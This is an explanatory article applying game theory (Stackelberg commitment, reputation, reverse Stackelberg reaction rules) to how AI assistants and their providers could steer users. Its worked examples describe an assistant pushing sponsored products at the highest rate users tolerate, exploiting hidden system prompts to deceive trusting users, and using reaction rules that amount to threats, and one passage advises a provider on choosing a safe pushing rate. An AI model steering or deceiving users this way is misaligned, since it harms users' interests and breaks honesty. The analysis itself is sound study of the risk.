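# Game-theoretic models of how AI assistants steer their users

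## Leaders, followers and the value of moving first

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each party's result depends on the others' choices as well as its own. A conversation with an AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is one of these situations. What the provider (the company that trains or deploys the assistant) earns may depend on whether users trust the answers, and what users gain depends on how the assistant answers. Researchers use game-theoretic models to study how far an assistant can steer users, which means choosing a way of answering because it will change their behaviour towards an outcome the provider or the assistant's training favours. The interesting case is when users are not fooled and do the best they can for themselves.

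In game theory, a game consists of players, the actions available to each, and a payoff for each player under every combination of actions. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for that player. An assistant's payoff represents whatever objective its design and training make it pursue, so treating it as a player does not imply that it has wishes. That objective may be close to the provider's revenue or somewhat different from it.

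### The recommendation game

A very small game illustrates most of the theory. A user asks an assistant which product to buy. The assistant can push a sponsored option or give impartial advice on everything on the market. Without knowing which the assistant has done, the user must either rely on the advice or check elsewhere. In each cell below, the assistant's payoff comes first and the user's second.

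| | User checks | User relies |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant pushes | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Assistant advises evenly | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

The assistant gets a payoff of 1 for any conversation, 1 more for pushing the sponsored option, and 2 more if the user relies on the answer. The user gets 1 for checking an answer that pushes the sponsored option or relying on a balanced one, and 0 for relying on a pushed answer or checking a balanced one.

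These payoffs come from a standard teaching example and were not measured on a real assistant. The story about sponsored products is an addition to that example. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) uses exactly these payoffs for two unnamed players. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) uses the same table with each of the first player's payoffs one lower, which doesn't change the reasoning.

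A player's best response is the action that serves them best, given what the other player does. The user's best response to a pushed answer is to check, which gives the user 1 instead of 0, and their best response to an even answer is to rely on it. The assistant's best response is always to push, which gives it 2 instead of 1 if the user checks and 4 instead of 3 if the user relies. Pushing is therefore strictly dominant, meaning that it is better for the assistant whatever the user does.

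Suppose neither side can commit to an action in advance. The user can see from the table that the assistant will push, and therefore checks. This pair of actions is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning that each action is a best response to the other. The assistant gets 2 and the user gets 1. If the assistant gave even-handed advice and the user relied on it, the assistant would get 3 and the user would be no worse off. But that outcome is not stable without some kind of commitment, because once the user relies, the assistant does better by pushing.

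### Commitment to one action

Now the assistant chooses first, and the user can see its choice, which it cannot take back. If it commits to pushing, the user checks and the assistant gets 2, as before. If it commits to even-handed advice, the user relies on it and the assistant gets 3, because it loses the 1 from pushing but gains 2 from the user's reliance.

The leader commits first, and the follower sees the commitment and reacts to it. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader picks the commitment that serves it best, given the follower's best response. *A Game-Theoretic Framework for AI Governance* (Zhang, Yue and Fang, 2022) casts regulators and AI firms in these two roles and describes the leader's strategy as "the best response to the best response". In a Nash equilibrium, each player takes the other's behaviour as fixed, whereas a Stackelberg leader predicts how the follower would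 respond to each possible commitment and chooses accordingly.

The idea goes back to the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, whose 1934 book appeared in English as *Market Structure and Equilibrium* (2011). In the textbook version of his model, two firms compete on quantity, and a firm that can commit to an output before its rival chooses earns more than it would if both chose at once.

An assistant resembles such a firm because its provider decides how it will answer before any particular user arrives, and then applies that policy to millions of people. A single user's reaction does not change the policy, so each user has to take it as given, while the provider can anticipate how users in general will react.

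Conitzer lists two requirements for commitment in this model: the leader cannot backtrack, and the follower sees the commitment before moving. An announcement alone meets neither. If the assistant merely declared that it would advise evenly, it could still earn an extra 1 by pushing, whatever the user did. The user would know this and check, and the assistant would again earn only 2. The assistant therefore gains only if the user believes the commitment and has good reason to, which is open to doubt with real assistants. Oddly, the assistant does better with fewer options, since a version that could not push would earn 3 instead of 2.

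### Commitment to a mixture

The assistant can do better than always advising evenly by committing to a mixed strategy, a plan that gives each action a probability. It pushes with probability p and advises evenly the rest of the time. Over millions of conversations, p is in effect the share of answers that carry the push. The user knows p but cannot tell whether a particular answer is a push.

A user who relies gets 1 whenever the answer is even, for an average payoff of 1 − p. A user who checks gets 1 whenever the answer is pushed, for an average of p. Relying is therefore at least as good as checking when p is at most 1/2. If the user relies, the assistant gets 4 with probability p and 3 otherwise, for an average of 3 + p. If the user checks, the assistant gets 2 with probability p and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1 + p.

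| Share of pushed answers (p) | User's payoff from relying | User's payoff from checking | User's best response | Assistant's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | rely | 3 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | rely | 3.25 |
| 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.49 | rely | 3.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | either | 3.5 if the user relies |
| 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.51 | check | 1.51 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | check | 2 |

The assistant's best commitment is to push half the time, for a payoff of 3.5, compared with 2 without commitment. The rise from 2 to 3 comes from eliminating the effort of checking and leaves the user's payoff at 1. The rise from 3 to 3.5 is a transfer from the user, whose payoff falls from 1 to 0.5. Both changes count as steering, even though the first doesn't harm the user, because in each the assistant chooses its commitment for its effect on the user's behaviour.

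Garrido-Merchán concludes from the same numbers that a leader restricted to deterministic policies captures none of the gain from commitment. This looks like a mistake, because simply committing to even advice is a deterministic policy and already captures 1 of the 1.5 gained.

The user in this outcome knows the policy and does the arithmetic correctly, but still ends up worse off than against an assistant that always pushes. The user's payoff is just the chance of treating the answer correctly. An assistant that always pushes or never pushes is perfectly predictable, so the user gets 1 against it. An assistant that pushes half the time is as hard to predict as possible, and the user averages only 0.5, the same as a user who had never heard of the policy and tossed a coin to decide whether to check. In this game, the best commitment for the assistant is therefore the worst one for the user.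 This result depends on the payoffs and does not hold in every game.

The scheme works only if the user knows the odds but can't see the outcome. Conitzer stresses that committing to a mixture differs from randomising over which action to commit to. Suppose the assistant revealed the outcome by visibly labelling every pushed answer before the user decided what to do. The user would check the labelled answers and rely on the others. At p = 1/2, the assistant would then average 2.5 and the user's payoff would return to 1. More generally, the assistant would average 3 − p, which is highest when it never pushes. Within the model, a reliable label removes the whole advantage of mixing and leaves only the harmless part of the gain.

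### What sets the size of the gain

The user's payoffs alone determine when the user stops relying on the assistant, but how much the assistant gains from reaching that point depends on its own payoffs. *Computing Stackelberg Equilibria of Large General-Sum Games* (Blum, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the follower has the same payoffs as the user here, but the leader gains far more when the follower switches. The best commitment is again an even split, but it raises the leader's payoff from 1 in the Nash equilibrium to 7.5.

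Changing the user's payoffs moves the threshold instead. Suppose relying on even advice were worth 2 to the user, with all else unchanged. Relying would then give the user 2(1 − p) on average and checking would give p, so the user would rely until two in three answers were pushed. The more even advice is worth, the more pushing a rational user will tolerate. At the threshold, the assistant would get about 3.67 and the user about 0.67, which is again less than the 1 the user gets without commitment.

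To find the leader's optimum in a larger game, one works out, for each of the follower's actions, the best commitment that makes that action a best response, and then chooses the best of these commitments. In the recommendation game, if the assistant wants the user to check, p must be at least 1/2, and the best choice is p = 1, for a payoff of 2. If it wants the user to rely, p must be at most 1/2, and the best choice is p = 1/2, for a payoff of 3.5. Conitzer sets out this procedure as a series of linear programs (optimisation problems whose objective and constraints are weighted sums), which computers solve quickly if someone can list all the actions. An assistant has far too many possible ways of answering to list. Blum and colleagues show that in some games with very large action sets, even getting arbitrarily close to the leader's optimum is computationally intractable, so the two-by-two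 calculation poorly represents how a provider would arrive at a policy.

Committing to a single action can backfire. A player of rock-paper-scissors who commits to rock, and lets the opponent see it, loses. A leader that can commit to a mixed strategy does at least as well as in the Nash equilibrium it likes best, provided that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favor. This is because the leader can always commit to its own part of that equilibrium, and the follower's part is then still a best response. *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (2024) makes the same distinction between mixed and pure commitments.

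However, the leader gains nothing by moving first in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, because the best mixed commitment yields exactly the Nash payoff. Moving first helps the leader only when the two sides' interests partly overlap. They do when an assistant's payoff rises with the user's reliance and the user would like to avoid the effort of checking.

The best-known practical uses of the theory are in settings where the players' interests are largely opposed. Airport police in Los Angeles, the US Coast Guard and the Federal Air Marshals have all adopted Stackelberg models, with the security force as leader and the attacker as follower. Conitzer reports that in a broad class of these security games, every optimal mixed commitment for the defender is also a Nash equilibrium strategy, so a defender who follows it need not worry much about whether the attacker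 observes the commitment. By contrast, pushing half the time is not part of any Nash equilibrium of the recommendation game, so the assistant's policy fails unless users believe it is committed to it.

### When the user is indifferent

At p = 1/2, relying and checking both give the user 0.5, so the definition of a best response does not determine which the user will choose. The assistant gets 3.5 if the user relies but only 1.5 if the user checks.

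The usual assumption is that an indifferent follower does what the leader prefers. Zhang and colleagues call this optimistic tie-breaking, as opposed to pessimistic tie-breaking, in which the follower picks whatever is worst for the leader. The outcome under the optimistic rule is called the strong Stackelberg equilibrium. *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (2023), like many other papers, uses it to define the leader's optimum.

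Without the convention, the recommendation game has no best commitment. For any p below 1/2, a slightly higher p gives the assistant a higher payoff, but at 1/2 the payoff drops. The convention removes that drop and makes 1/2 the best commitment. The model loses almost no realism here, since an assistant that pushes 49 per cent of the time gets 3.49 from a user who strictly prefers to rely.

That defence fails in some games, where no small change to the commitment will turn the tie into a strict preference. The leader's payoff then depends on how the follower breaks the tie. Later results in the theory of commitment rely on the same convention because, as in the example, a leader that takes as much as it can tends to leave the follower only just willing to go along.

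Pushing one percentage point too rarely lowers the assistant's payoff by 0.01, while pushing one point too often lowers it by 1.99. A provider unsure how often it can push before users change their response would do well to stay somewhat below its estimate of that threshold. If users' choices are noisy, the best rate has to be recalculated.

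## When an assistant counts as committed

In the recommendation game, the assistant gets a payoff above 2 only if it is committed to its way of answering. To be committed, it must fix that way of answering before the user acts and keep to it even when abandoning it would bring a higher payoff. The user must also know the assistant's way of answering, or be able to learn it in time to react.

In this game, the assistant would gain 1 by pushing, so it counts as committed only if something prevents pushing or offsets that gain. The assistant may be technically unable to push, or a contract or a regulator may impose a fine for it. The expected fine has to exceed 1, so if only one pushed answer in ten is detected, the fine has to exceed 10. The risk of losing a good reputation can also offset the gain.

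### Hard cases

A language model's weights, the numbers set by training, stay the same from one conversation to the next. This gives only partial commitment, because the weights fix only a rule for producing answers. With the same weights, a model can push the sponsored product to a user who sounds trusting and give even-handed advice to a sceptical one. The provider can also change the answers without changing the weights, by adding instructions or filters. Users can't tell from the weights what policy the model follows, though outsiders can test how it behaves. The case for commitment is strongest when anyone can download the weights, since the provider cannot alter the copies that people already hold.

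A system prompt is standing instructions that a business places before the user's first message, usually out of the user's sight. The business fixes the prompt in advance but can rewrite it overnight, and users can't react to instructions they can't see. If a hidden prompt calls for even-handed advice, the assistant loses the benefit of the commitment, because a user who expects a push will check. If the prompt calls for a push and users rely on the advice because they wrongly believe it is balanced, the assistant gets 4 per conversation, more than the 3.5 it gets from the best possible commitment. Stackelberg theory assumes that the follower has correct beliefs about the policy, so the 3.5 maximum doesn't apply when the assistant deceives users in this way.

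Some providers publish a behaviour specification, a document describing how their models should answer, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Anyone can read these documents, but the trained model may not follow them, the provider can revise them, and they rule out some behaviour without settling the rest. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (Conitzer, 2016) studies followers who can observe some aspects of the leader's behaviour but not others. A user who can read the specification but not the system prompt is in roughly this position.

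Suppose a provider promises only that at most one answer in four will contain a push. Pushing always benefits the assistant, so users should expect it to push as often as the limit allows. They still do best to rely on it, and the assistant gets 3.25. If the limit is 60 per cent, users expect pushes 60 per cent of the time and check, so the assistant gets 1.6. This is less than the 2 it would get with no limit, by pushing every time to users who check. A leader that can commit to an exact mixture does not risk being worse off than with no commitment. A leader that can commit only to a range of actions does, and Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier show in *The Limits of Commitment* that this happens with some sets of available ranges.

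Specifications are also long and take time to read. *The Fragility of Commitment* (Morgan and Vardy, 2013) shows that in many standard games, commitment loses its value if observing the leader lowers the follower's payoff even slightly. A follower who is sure what the leader has done won't look, and the leader then has no reason to keep its commitment.

The recommendation game can avoid this problem if both sides randomise. Suppose looking reduces the user's payoff by 0.05. In one equilibrium, half of users look, the assistant pushes 5 per cent of the time, and its average payoff is still 3. More generally, if a share r of users would find out about a push and check, while the rest rely on the advice regardless, the assistant gets 4 − 2r from pushing and 3 from even-handed advice. It therefore has no reason to push as long as at least half of its users would find out. Users need not read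 the document themselves if journalists or researchers do it for them. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, also finds an equilibrium in which commitment keeps its full value, in contests where the follower can give up some payoff for a more precise view of the leader.

If the provider updates a model every few weeks, the assistant is committed to a policy only until the next update. Whether that is long enough depends on whether users' beliefs change faster than the policy. An assistant that has earned trust with even-handed advice and then starts pushing gets a payoff of 4 per conversation instead of 3 while users still rely on it, but at most 2 once they notice and start checking. It therefore gains 1 per conversation before users notice and loses at least 1 per conversation afterwards. If early and late conversations count equally,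 the assistant can benefit from the switch only if users take longer to notice it than they then take to start relying on the assistant again.

An assistant that adapts within a conversation can still be committed, as long as its designers fixed the rule by which it adapts and the user can anticipate that rule. If it instead chooses its best response after each user action, it isn't leading. The user can then anticipate its reactions and may even become the leader.

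### Who the leader is

The leader could be the model, the provider, or a business that deploys the model, such as a shop whose shopping assistant runs on another company's system. Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins (2024), in *Generative AI as Economic Agents*, argue for treating the AI as an economic agent with information, a set of actions (the messages it can send) and implicit preferences that come from its training. In their framework, the user and the AI exchange messages, at some cost to the user, and then the user alone decides what to do. The AI's payoff depends on the transcript and the facts of the world but not directly on the user's decision, so Immorlica and colleagues conclude that "there can be no temptation to persuade".

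If so, the model can't be the leader in the recommendation game, where the assistant's payoff rises by 2 when the user relies. That gain must go to someone who still has a stake after the conversation ends, such as a provider selling subscriptions or a shop selling products. Immorlica and colleagues treat the firm behind the AI as a possible extension of their framework, but a theory of steering must include that firm.

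Their separation is also incomplete, because they allow the AI's payoff to depend on how well the user is *expected* to do, according to some model of user behaviour. A provider could also reward the AI for transcripts after which the user is expected to rely on it. The AI would then act as if it wanted the user to rely on it, even though nothing after the transcript affects its payoff. Immorlica and colleagues themselves warn that an AI optimised for how helpful it seems in the moment may be too convincing, or too quick to suggest something new. They give an example in which a rational user gains nothing from an AI that provides only accurate information.

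Here, the leader is whoever chooses the assistant's policy by anticipating how users will react, and can stick to it. This is usually the provider. A business that writes its own system prompt can lead within the limits the provider sets, and the provider then leads both the business and its users.

### When the user sees the choice imperfectly

An assistant that cannot reverse its choice may still lose the benefit of commitment if users see that choice with slight errors. *Commitment and observability in games* (Bagwell, 1995) points out that models of commitment assume both that one player moves first and that the other sees the move perfectly. Bagwell keeps the first assumption but drops the second. *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example* (Oechssler and Schlag, 1997) presents his example with the same payoffs as the recommendation game, except that each of the leader's payoffs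 is 1 lower.

In this model, the assistant chooses once between pushing and advising evenly. The user then gets a sign of which it chose, perhaps from a review or a few trial questions, and the sign is wrong one time in a hundred. The user knows the payoffs and the error rate. Neither player randomises, and in equilibrium each correctly expects what the other will do.

Suppose the user is certain that the assistant advises evenly. They will then dismiss any sign of a push as noise and rely on the assistant whatever the sign shows. But the assistant gets a payoff of 4 from pushing such a user and only 3 from advising evenly, so the user's certainty was misplaced.

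Suppose the user is certain that the assistant pushes. They likewise dismiss any sign of even-handedness as an error and always check. The assistant's best response is to push, which yields 2 instead of 1, so the user's expectation is correct. This is the only equilibrium without randomising, and it is the same as in the game with no first mover. An error rate of one in a million would give the same result. With no errors, only a push can produce a sign of a push, so the user would check on seeing one, and the assistant would prefer to advise evenly.

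The argument depends on the user's certainty. *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (van Damme and Hurkens, 1997) shows that Bagwell's result holds only if mixed strategies are ruled out, and that his game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the Stackelberg outcome when the noise is small. If the error rate is ε, the assistant pushes with probability ε in this equilibrium. A sign of a push is then as likely to be right as wrong, because a correctly reported push has probability ε(1 − ε) and even advice misreported as a push has probability (1 − ε)ε. After such a sign the user is indifferent about checking, and checks with probability 1/(2 − 4ε), which makes the assistant indifferent about pushing. The assistant averages about 2.99 when the error rate is 1 per cent and 2.875 when it is 10 per cent, so it keeps nearly all of the gain from 2 to 3. *Imperfectly Observable Commitments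 in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) extends the result to games with more players. Barring coincidences in the payoffs, at least one of the noise-free outcomes always survives approximately intact when the noise is small.

Bagwell's equilibrium also exists, so the theory does not determine which of the two to expect. Oechssler and Schlag examined several processes by which large populations might learn to play the game, and in all but one the leader could end up with no advantage. In one broad class of these processes, players imitate success or respond to recent play, and occasionally make random mistakes. The leader then almost certainly has no advantage in the long run if mistakes are rare and the population is larger than 1/ε, which is 100 players at an error rate of 1 per cent.

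*Perfect versus imperfect observability* (Huck and Müller, 1998) reports a laboratory experiment in which people did the opposite. Economics students in Berlin played a similar game for money, with a new opponent each round. They drew chips from an urn to decide whether the follower would get a true or a false signal. With 1 per cent noise, 13 of 20 leaders chose the Stackelberg action in the first round and 19 of 20 in the fifth. With 10 per cent noise, in a session of ten rounds, only 3 of 11 leaders chose it in the first round, but 9 of 11 did in each of the last three. The followers mostly trusted the signals, giving the distrustful response to a favourable signal in only 16 of 212 cases, and the leaders seem to have learned to count on this.

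The ten-round experiment can't refute a result about the very long run, but it is probably the better guide to how people treat an assistant. Few users are sure enough of an assistant's policy to ignore direct evidence against it.

All of this concerns a commitment to a single action. A commitment to push half the time is much harder to observe. Even if a user always learned afterwards which answers were pushed, their estimate of how often the assistant pushes would have a standard error of about 16 percentage points after ten conversations, so users would have to pool their observations.

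### Reputation

A provider may not need to show its policy if users can see its past answers. In *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, Levine and Fudenberg (1989) model one long-lived player who faces a stream of opponents, each of whom plays once and has seen all previous play. There is some chance, however small, that the long-lived player is a type that always plays its Stackelberg action. Levine and Fudenberg prove that a sufficiently patient long-lived player then earns at least close to its Stackelberg payoff in every Nash equilibrium.

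*Reputation Effects in Repeated Games* (Wolitzky 2024), written for students at MIT, gives the proof, which limits how many users ever check. Suppose the assistant always advises evenly, and users start with a 1 in 100 belief that it is of a kind that always does so. A user checks only if they think a push is at least as likely as even advice. Each time such a user turns out to have received even advice, the next user's belief that the assistant is of this kind at least doubles, by Bayes' rule for updating probabilities. A probability of 1 in 100 can double only six times without passing 1, so at most six users ever check. If the starting belief is one in a million, at most 19 do.

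The assistant gets 1 from each of these users and 3 from everyone else. If each user counts for 1 per cent less than the one before, and the initial belief is 1 in 100, its average payoff is at least 2.88. This holds even if the assistant isn't the honest kind, because it can always imitate that kind, so in any equilibrium it gets at least as much as it would by imitating.

That argument covers the commitment that earns 3. *Maintaining a Reputation when Strategies are Imperfectly Observed* extends the result to any strategy, including a mixed one, as long as others can infer the player's strategy statistically from observed outcomes. An assistant with a reputation for pushing just under half the time could then earn close to 3.5.

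Some of these assumptions fit assistants well. A provider expects to be in business for years, no single user matters enough to change its policy, and some users probably think it might be honest by design. The assumption that everyone sees all previous play fits badly, because conversations are private and a user who relied on a pushed answer may never find out. Reviews and audits reveal only some of this. One business's conduct can also affect the reputation of others that use the same model. A shop that adds a push to its own prompt keeps all the profit, while every other business using the model may lose users' trust.

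Users can also leave. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) studies relationships that may end early, where reputation-building can fail, and identifies the conditions under which the patient player still gets the Stackelberg payoff.

A reputation may not last either. Wolitzky describes a 2004 result by Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson in which other players see only noisy signals of past behaviour. Once they are confident that the long-lived player will behave well, they attribute an occasional lapse to noise. The player therefore lapses, and over time this destroys its reputation. Later work found that reputation persists if the player's type has a small chance of changing at any time, because nobody ever becomes sure of it. Frequent model updates might have this effect. In another model Wolitzky covers, people remember only recent behaviour, so the long-lived player behaves well until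 its visible record is clean, exploits the resulting trust, and then starts again.

Another problem arises when an assistant remembers individual users, which makes them long-lived players too. The theorem can then fail, because a user who has seen only good behaviour may suspect that it will last only until they start relying on the assistant.

### Four tests for steering

A committed assistant may have no influence on its users, or may influence them without steering them. An assistant steers its users in the game-theoretic sense if it passes four tests:

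1. The leader's aim differs from the user's. It needn't be opposed, and the user may lose nothing.
2. The leader fixed the policy before the exchange began.
3. The leader selected the policy for the reaction it causes. This includes training that rewards answers for making users rely or come back, even if nobody planned the resulting behaviour. Records of how a provider chose between versions of its assistant would be good evidence.
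4. Users behave differently from a comparison group that met a different policy, ideally with chance deciding who met which.

Accidental influence fails the test of selection. Immorlica and colleagues give the example of a person choosing between two styles for an email. The right style has a payoff of 5 and the wrong one a payoff of −10. Thinking carefully always finds the right style but subtracts 4, leaving 1. An AI whose own payoff depends only on accuracy gives advice that is right 90 per cent of the time, and using it subtracts 1. Following the advice therefore yields 2.5 on average, so a rational user stops thinking carefully and picks the wrong style one time in ten. The AI has changed the user's behaviour considerably, but nobody selected its way of answering in order to do that.

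Honest persuasion changes a user's mind about a product by giving them true and relevant reasons and leaving them to judge. A commitment to even-handed advice contains no argument about any product and changes only what the user expects of the assistant. The two overlap when a provider chooses which true facts its assistant will mention based on how users react. This counts as steering if the provider's aim differs from the user's and the choice of facts changes the user's behaviour, even though every statement is true.

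Manipulation, such as flattery or false urgency, bypasses a person's reasoning, while the steering in these models works through it. A user who relies on an assistant that pushes half the time has compared the payoffs correctly, and a full explanation of the policy would not change their choice. Explaining a flattery tactic, by contrast, would probably weaken it. Trusting users who are pushed products by the hidden prompt are a third case. They reason correctly but from a false belief, and telling them about the prompt would be enough to make them check.

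## Committing to a reaction rule instead of an action

In the recommendation game, the assistant pushes a fixed share of the time, whatever the user does. In conversations, the user usually writes first and the assistant answers, so the provider can decide in advance how the assistant will respond to each thing a user might do. This kind of commitment is called a reaction rule, and it can give the leader more power than committing to an action or a mixture.

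Suppose the assistant can tell before it answers whether the user will check, perhaps because checking means asking for links to other shops. It could then commit to pushing the sponsored option in 99 out of 100 answers to users who rely on it, and to advising evenly whenever a user will check. The user relies, because relying gives 0.01 on average and checking an even answer gives 0. The assistant gets 3.99, compared with 3.5 from its best mixture and a maximum of 4 in the table. The user gets 0.01, compared with 1 from an assistant that always pushes.

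The even-handed advice is the threat because it makes checking pointless. Giving it to a user who checks would reduce the assistant's payoff from 2 to 1, but no user checks, so the assistant never has to carry out the threat.

### Announcing first and acting second

*Information Structure, Stackelberg Games, and Incentive Controllability* (Ho, Luh and Muralidharan, 1981) distinguishes the order in which players announce their strategies from the order in which they act. The leader is whoever announces first, even if the follower acts first. The paper calls a game with this order "reversed", and it is now usually known as a reverse Stackelberg game. The leader announces a mapping from the follower's possible decisions to its own, and the follower then decides (*Reverse Stackelberg Games, Part II*, Groot, De Schutter and Hellendoorn, 2012).

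Ho and colleagues give the example of a regulated electricity monopoly with limited generating capacity. The company announces what it will charge for each level of consumption, customers decide how much to use, and the company bills them accordingly. Its permitted profit is highest when customers use exactly its full capacity. A fixed charge plus a constant price per unit can make that level of use the best choice for customers too.

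Groot, De Schutter and Hellendoorn (2016), in *Optimal Affine Leader Functions in Reverse Stackelberg Games*, point out that committing to one action is a special case of committing to a rule, in which the leader responds the same way whatever the follower does. A leader that can choose any rule therefore does at least as well as one that can only choose an action. However, finding the best rule is hard. Groot and colleagues prove that the general problem is at least strongly NP-hard, so no efficient method for solving every case is known or expected.

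The usual shortcut is to choose the target actions first. Ho and colleagues start with the pair of actions the leader would pick if it controlled both players. They then work out how the follower would respond to any given rule, and look for a rule that makes the follower's best response its half of that pair. If such a rule exists, the leader does as well as if it had chosen both actions.

### A worked example

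Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, designed a small game of this kind for experiments with people. The user chooses a number h and the machine chooses a number m. Each has a cost, and lower is better:

User's cost: h²/2 + 7m²/30 − hm/3 + 2h/15 − 22m/75 + 12/125

Machine's cost: m²/2 + h² − hm

The machine's cost is lowest at h = 0 and m = 0, and the user's at h = 0.1 and m = 0.7, with both costs reaching 0. The main conflict is therefore over m, where the two optimal values are much further apart.

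Setting the derivative of a player's cost with respect to their own number to zero gives that player's best response. The user's best response is h = m/3 − 2/15, and the machine's is m = h. The outcome depends on which player commits and whether they commit to an action or a reaction rule.

In the **Nash equilibrium**, nobody commits, so both equations must hold at once. Substituting m = h into the user's equation gives h = h/3 − 2/15, so h and m are both −0.2.

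**The machine commits to an action.** The machine chooses m given that the user will respond with h = m/3 − 2/15. Substituting this response into the machine's cost gives 5m²/18 + 2m/45 + 4/225, which is lowest at m = −0.08. The user then responds with h = −0.16.

**The user leads.** If the machine always gives its best response, the user knows that m will equal h. The user's cost becomes 2h²/5 − 4h/25 + 12/125, which is lowest at h = 0.2, so m is also 0.2.

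The machine commits to the rule m = 5h/11, which makes the user's cost 12/125 + 48h²/121. This cost is lowest at h = 0, so the user chooses h = 0, and the rule then sets m = 0.

| | h | m | Machine's cost | User's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.020 | 0.144 |
| Machine commits to an action | −0.16 | −0.08 | 0.016 | 0.108 |
| User leads | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.020 | 0.080 |
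| Machine commits to m = 5h/11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.096 |

Chasnov and colleagues give all of these outcomes except the machine's commitment to an action. That outcome and all the costs are added here, calculated from the two formulas. Chasnov and colleagues call the last outcome a reverse Stackelberg equilibrium and credit the concept to *A control-theoretic view on incentives* (Luh, Olsder and Ho, 1982).

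Committing to an action lowers the machine's cost only from 0.020 to 0.016, but committing to the rule lowers it to 0, the best the machine could do even if it chose the user's action too. Under the rule, the user's cost is 0.096. The rule therefore harms the user if the user would otherwise have led, with a cost of 0.080, but helps if the two would otherwise have reached the Nash equilibrium, where the user's cost is 0.144.

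The rule influences the user's choice through responses the machine never has to make. If the machine simply committed to m = 0, the user would choose h = −0.133, at a cost of 0.087 to the user and 0.018 to the machine. Under the rule, the machine also plays 0, but the user's cost is 0.096, only because of how the machine would have responded if the user had chosen something else.

A machine that always gives its best response is also following a rule, m = h, which makes the user the leader. The machine can take the lead back just by responding less strongly, with a slope of 5/11 instead of 1.

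### Why a straight line is enough

The rule m = 5h/11 is affine, meaning its graph is a straight line. It cancels whatever the user would gain by moving away from the target. At h = 0 and m = 0, lowering h by 0.01 would directly reduce the user's cost by about 0.0013. But the rule then lowers m by about 0.0045, which adds about 0.0013 to the user's cost because the user wants m to be higher. Raising h has the opposite effects, which also cancel. For larger moves the effects no longer cancel exactly, and the user always loses overall.

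The same argument works graphically, with h on one axis and m on the other. In this game, the points the user likes at least as much as the target fill an ellipse centred on the user's favourite outcome, with the target on its edge. Once the machine has committed to a rule, the user can only choose among the points on the rule's graph. If that graph is a straight line tangent to the ellipse at the target, it touches the ellipse nowhere else, so every other point on the line is worse for the user than the target.

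The slope of the tangent is the negative of the user's marginal cost of h divided by their marginal cost of m. At the target, these marginal costs are 2/15 and −22/75, so the slope is 5/11.

Zheng and Başar (1982), in *Existence and derivation of optimal affine incentive schemes for Stackelberg games*, prove this for a much larger class of games, including those in which each player chooses many numbers at once. The follower's cost must be smooth and strictly convex, so that the set of preferred points is rounded, with no flat sides or dents. The leader's action must also affect that cost at the target. A straight-line rule may fail when the follower's cost is not convex.

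The leader's own cost affects this construction only through the choice of target. A machine with a different aim could use the same method to hold the user at h = 0.5 and m = 0, with a slope of about 1.38. The user's cost would then be 0.288, twice that at the Nash equilibrium, even though the user would still be best-responding to the rule. The 0.096 in the table is fairly mild only because the machine's lowest-cost outcome happens not to be very bad for the user.

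### Threats and gentler rules

Under a cruder rule, the machine would play 0 if the user chose exactly 0, and −1 otherwise. A user who believed the machine would follow this rule would also choose 0. But if the user missed by 0.01, their cost would jump from 0.096 to 0.63, and the machine's cost would jump from 0 to 0.51. Under the straight-line rule, the same slip would add less than 0.0001 to either cost.

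Ho and colleagues warn that followers may not believe a threat that would also hurt the leader. In *Signaling-based Robust Incentive Designs with Randomized Monitoring*, Sanjari, Bose and Başar likewise prefer "soft" smooth rules to threats of a large reaction to a small deviation. The straight line also works well if the leader gets the slope slightly wrong. With a slope of 0.5, the user would choose h = 0.017, and the machine's cost would be about 0.0002.

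The machine still has to be committed to the gentler rule. At the target, m = 0 is its best response, so it has no reason to deviate. But if the user tests the rule by choosing h = 0.2, the rule requires m = 0.091, which gives the machine a loss of 0.026, whereas playing m = 0.2 would give it a loss of 0.020. If the user expects the machine to play 0.2 instead of following the rule, the user chooses h = 0.2 and gets the 0.080 that comes with leading.

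### When the leader has no leverage

The rule works because changes in m affect the user's cost. Suppose the machine's target were h = 0 and m = 22/35, or about 0.63. This is the user's favorite value of m when h is 0, so a small change in m would barely affect the user's cost. Raising h by 0.01 would still lower that cost by about 0.0007, and no straight-line rule could cancel the reduction. The tangent to the user's preferred set is vertical at this point, so it doesn't give a value of m for each h. Only a very abrupt rule, such as a threat to jump to m = −1, could keep the user at h = 0.

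In one of Ho and colleagues' examples, the required slope of the leader's linear reaction rule grows without limit as the leader's influence on the follower's payoff shrinks toward zero. At zero, no linear rule works.

An assistant that already gives users exactly as much help as they want can't steer them by varying that amount slightly. It can steer them this way only if they want more or less of something than they are getting. In the quadratic game, the user would like m to be about 0.63 when h is 0, but m is 0.

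### When the user can leave

So far, the user has had to choose some value of h. Now suppose they can also stop playing and use another service, with a loss of 0.09. Their smallest possible loss under the rule m = 5h/11 is 0.096, so they leave. They would also leave rather than accept the Nash equilibrium or the machine's best committed action, so the only outcome in the table they would accept is the one in which they lead.

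The machine can keep this user by giving up very little. If it targets h = 0.009 and m = 0.025 and sets the slope to about 0.47, the user's cost is just under 0.09 and the machine's is about 0.0002. Even if the user's cost of leaving were only 0.08, the same as the user's cost of leading, the machine could target h = 0.023 and m = 0.068. Its cost would then be 0.0013, far below the 0.020 it bears when the user leads.

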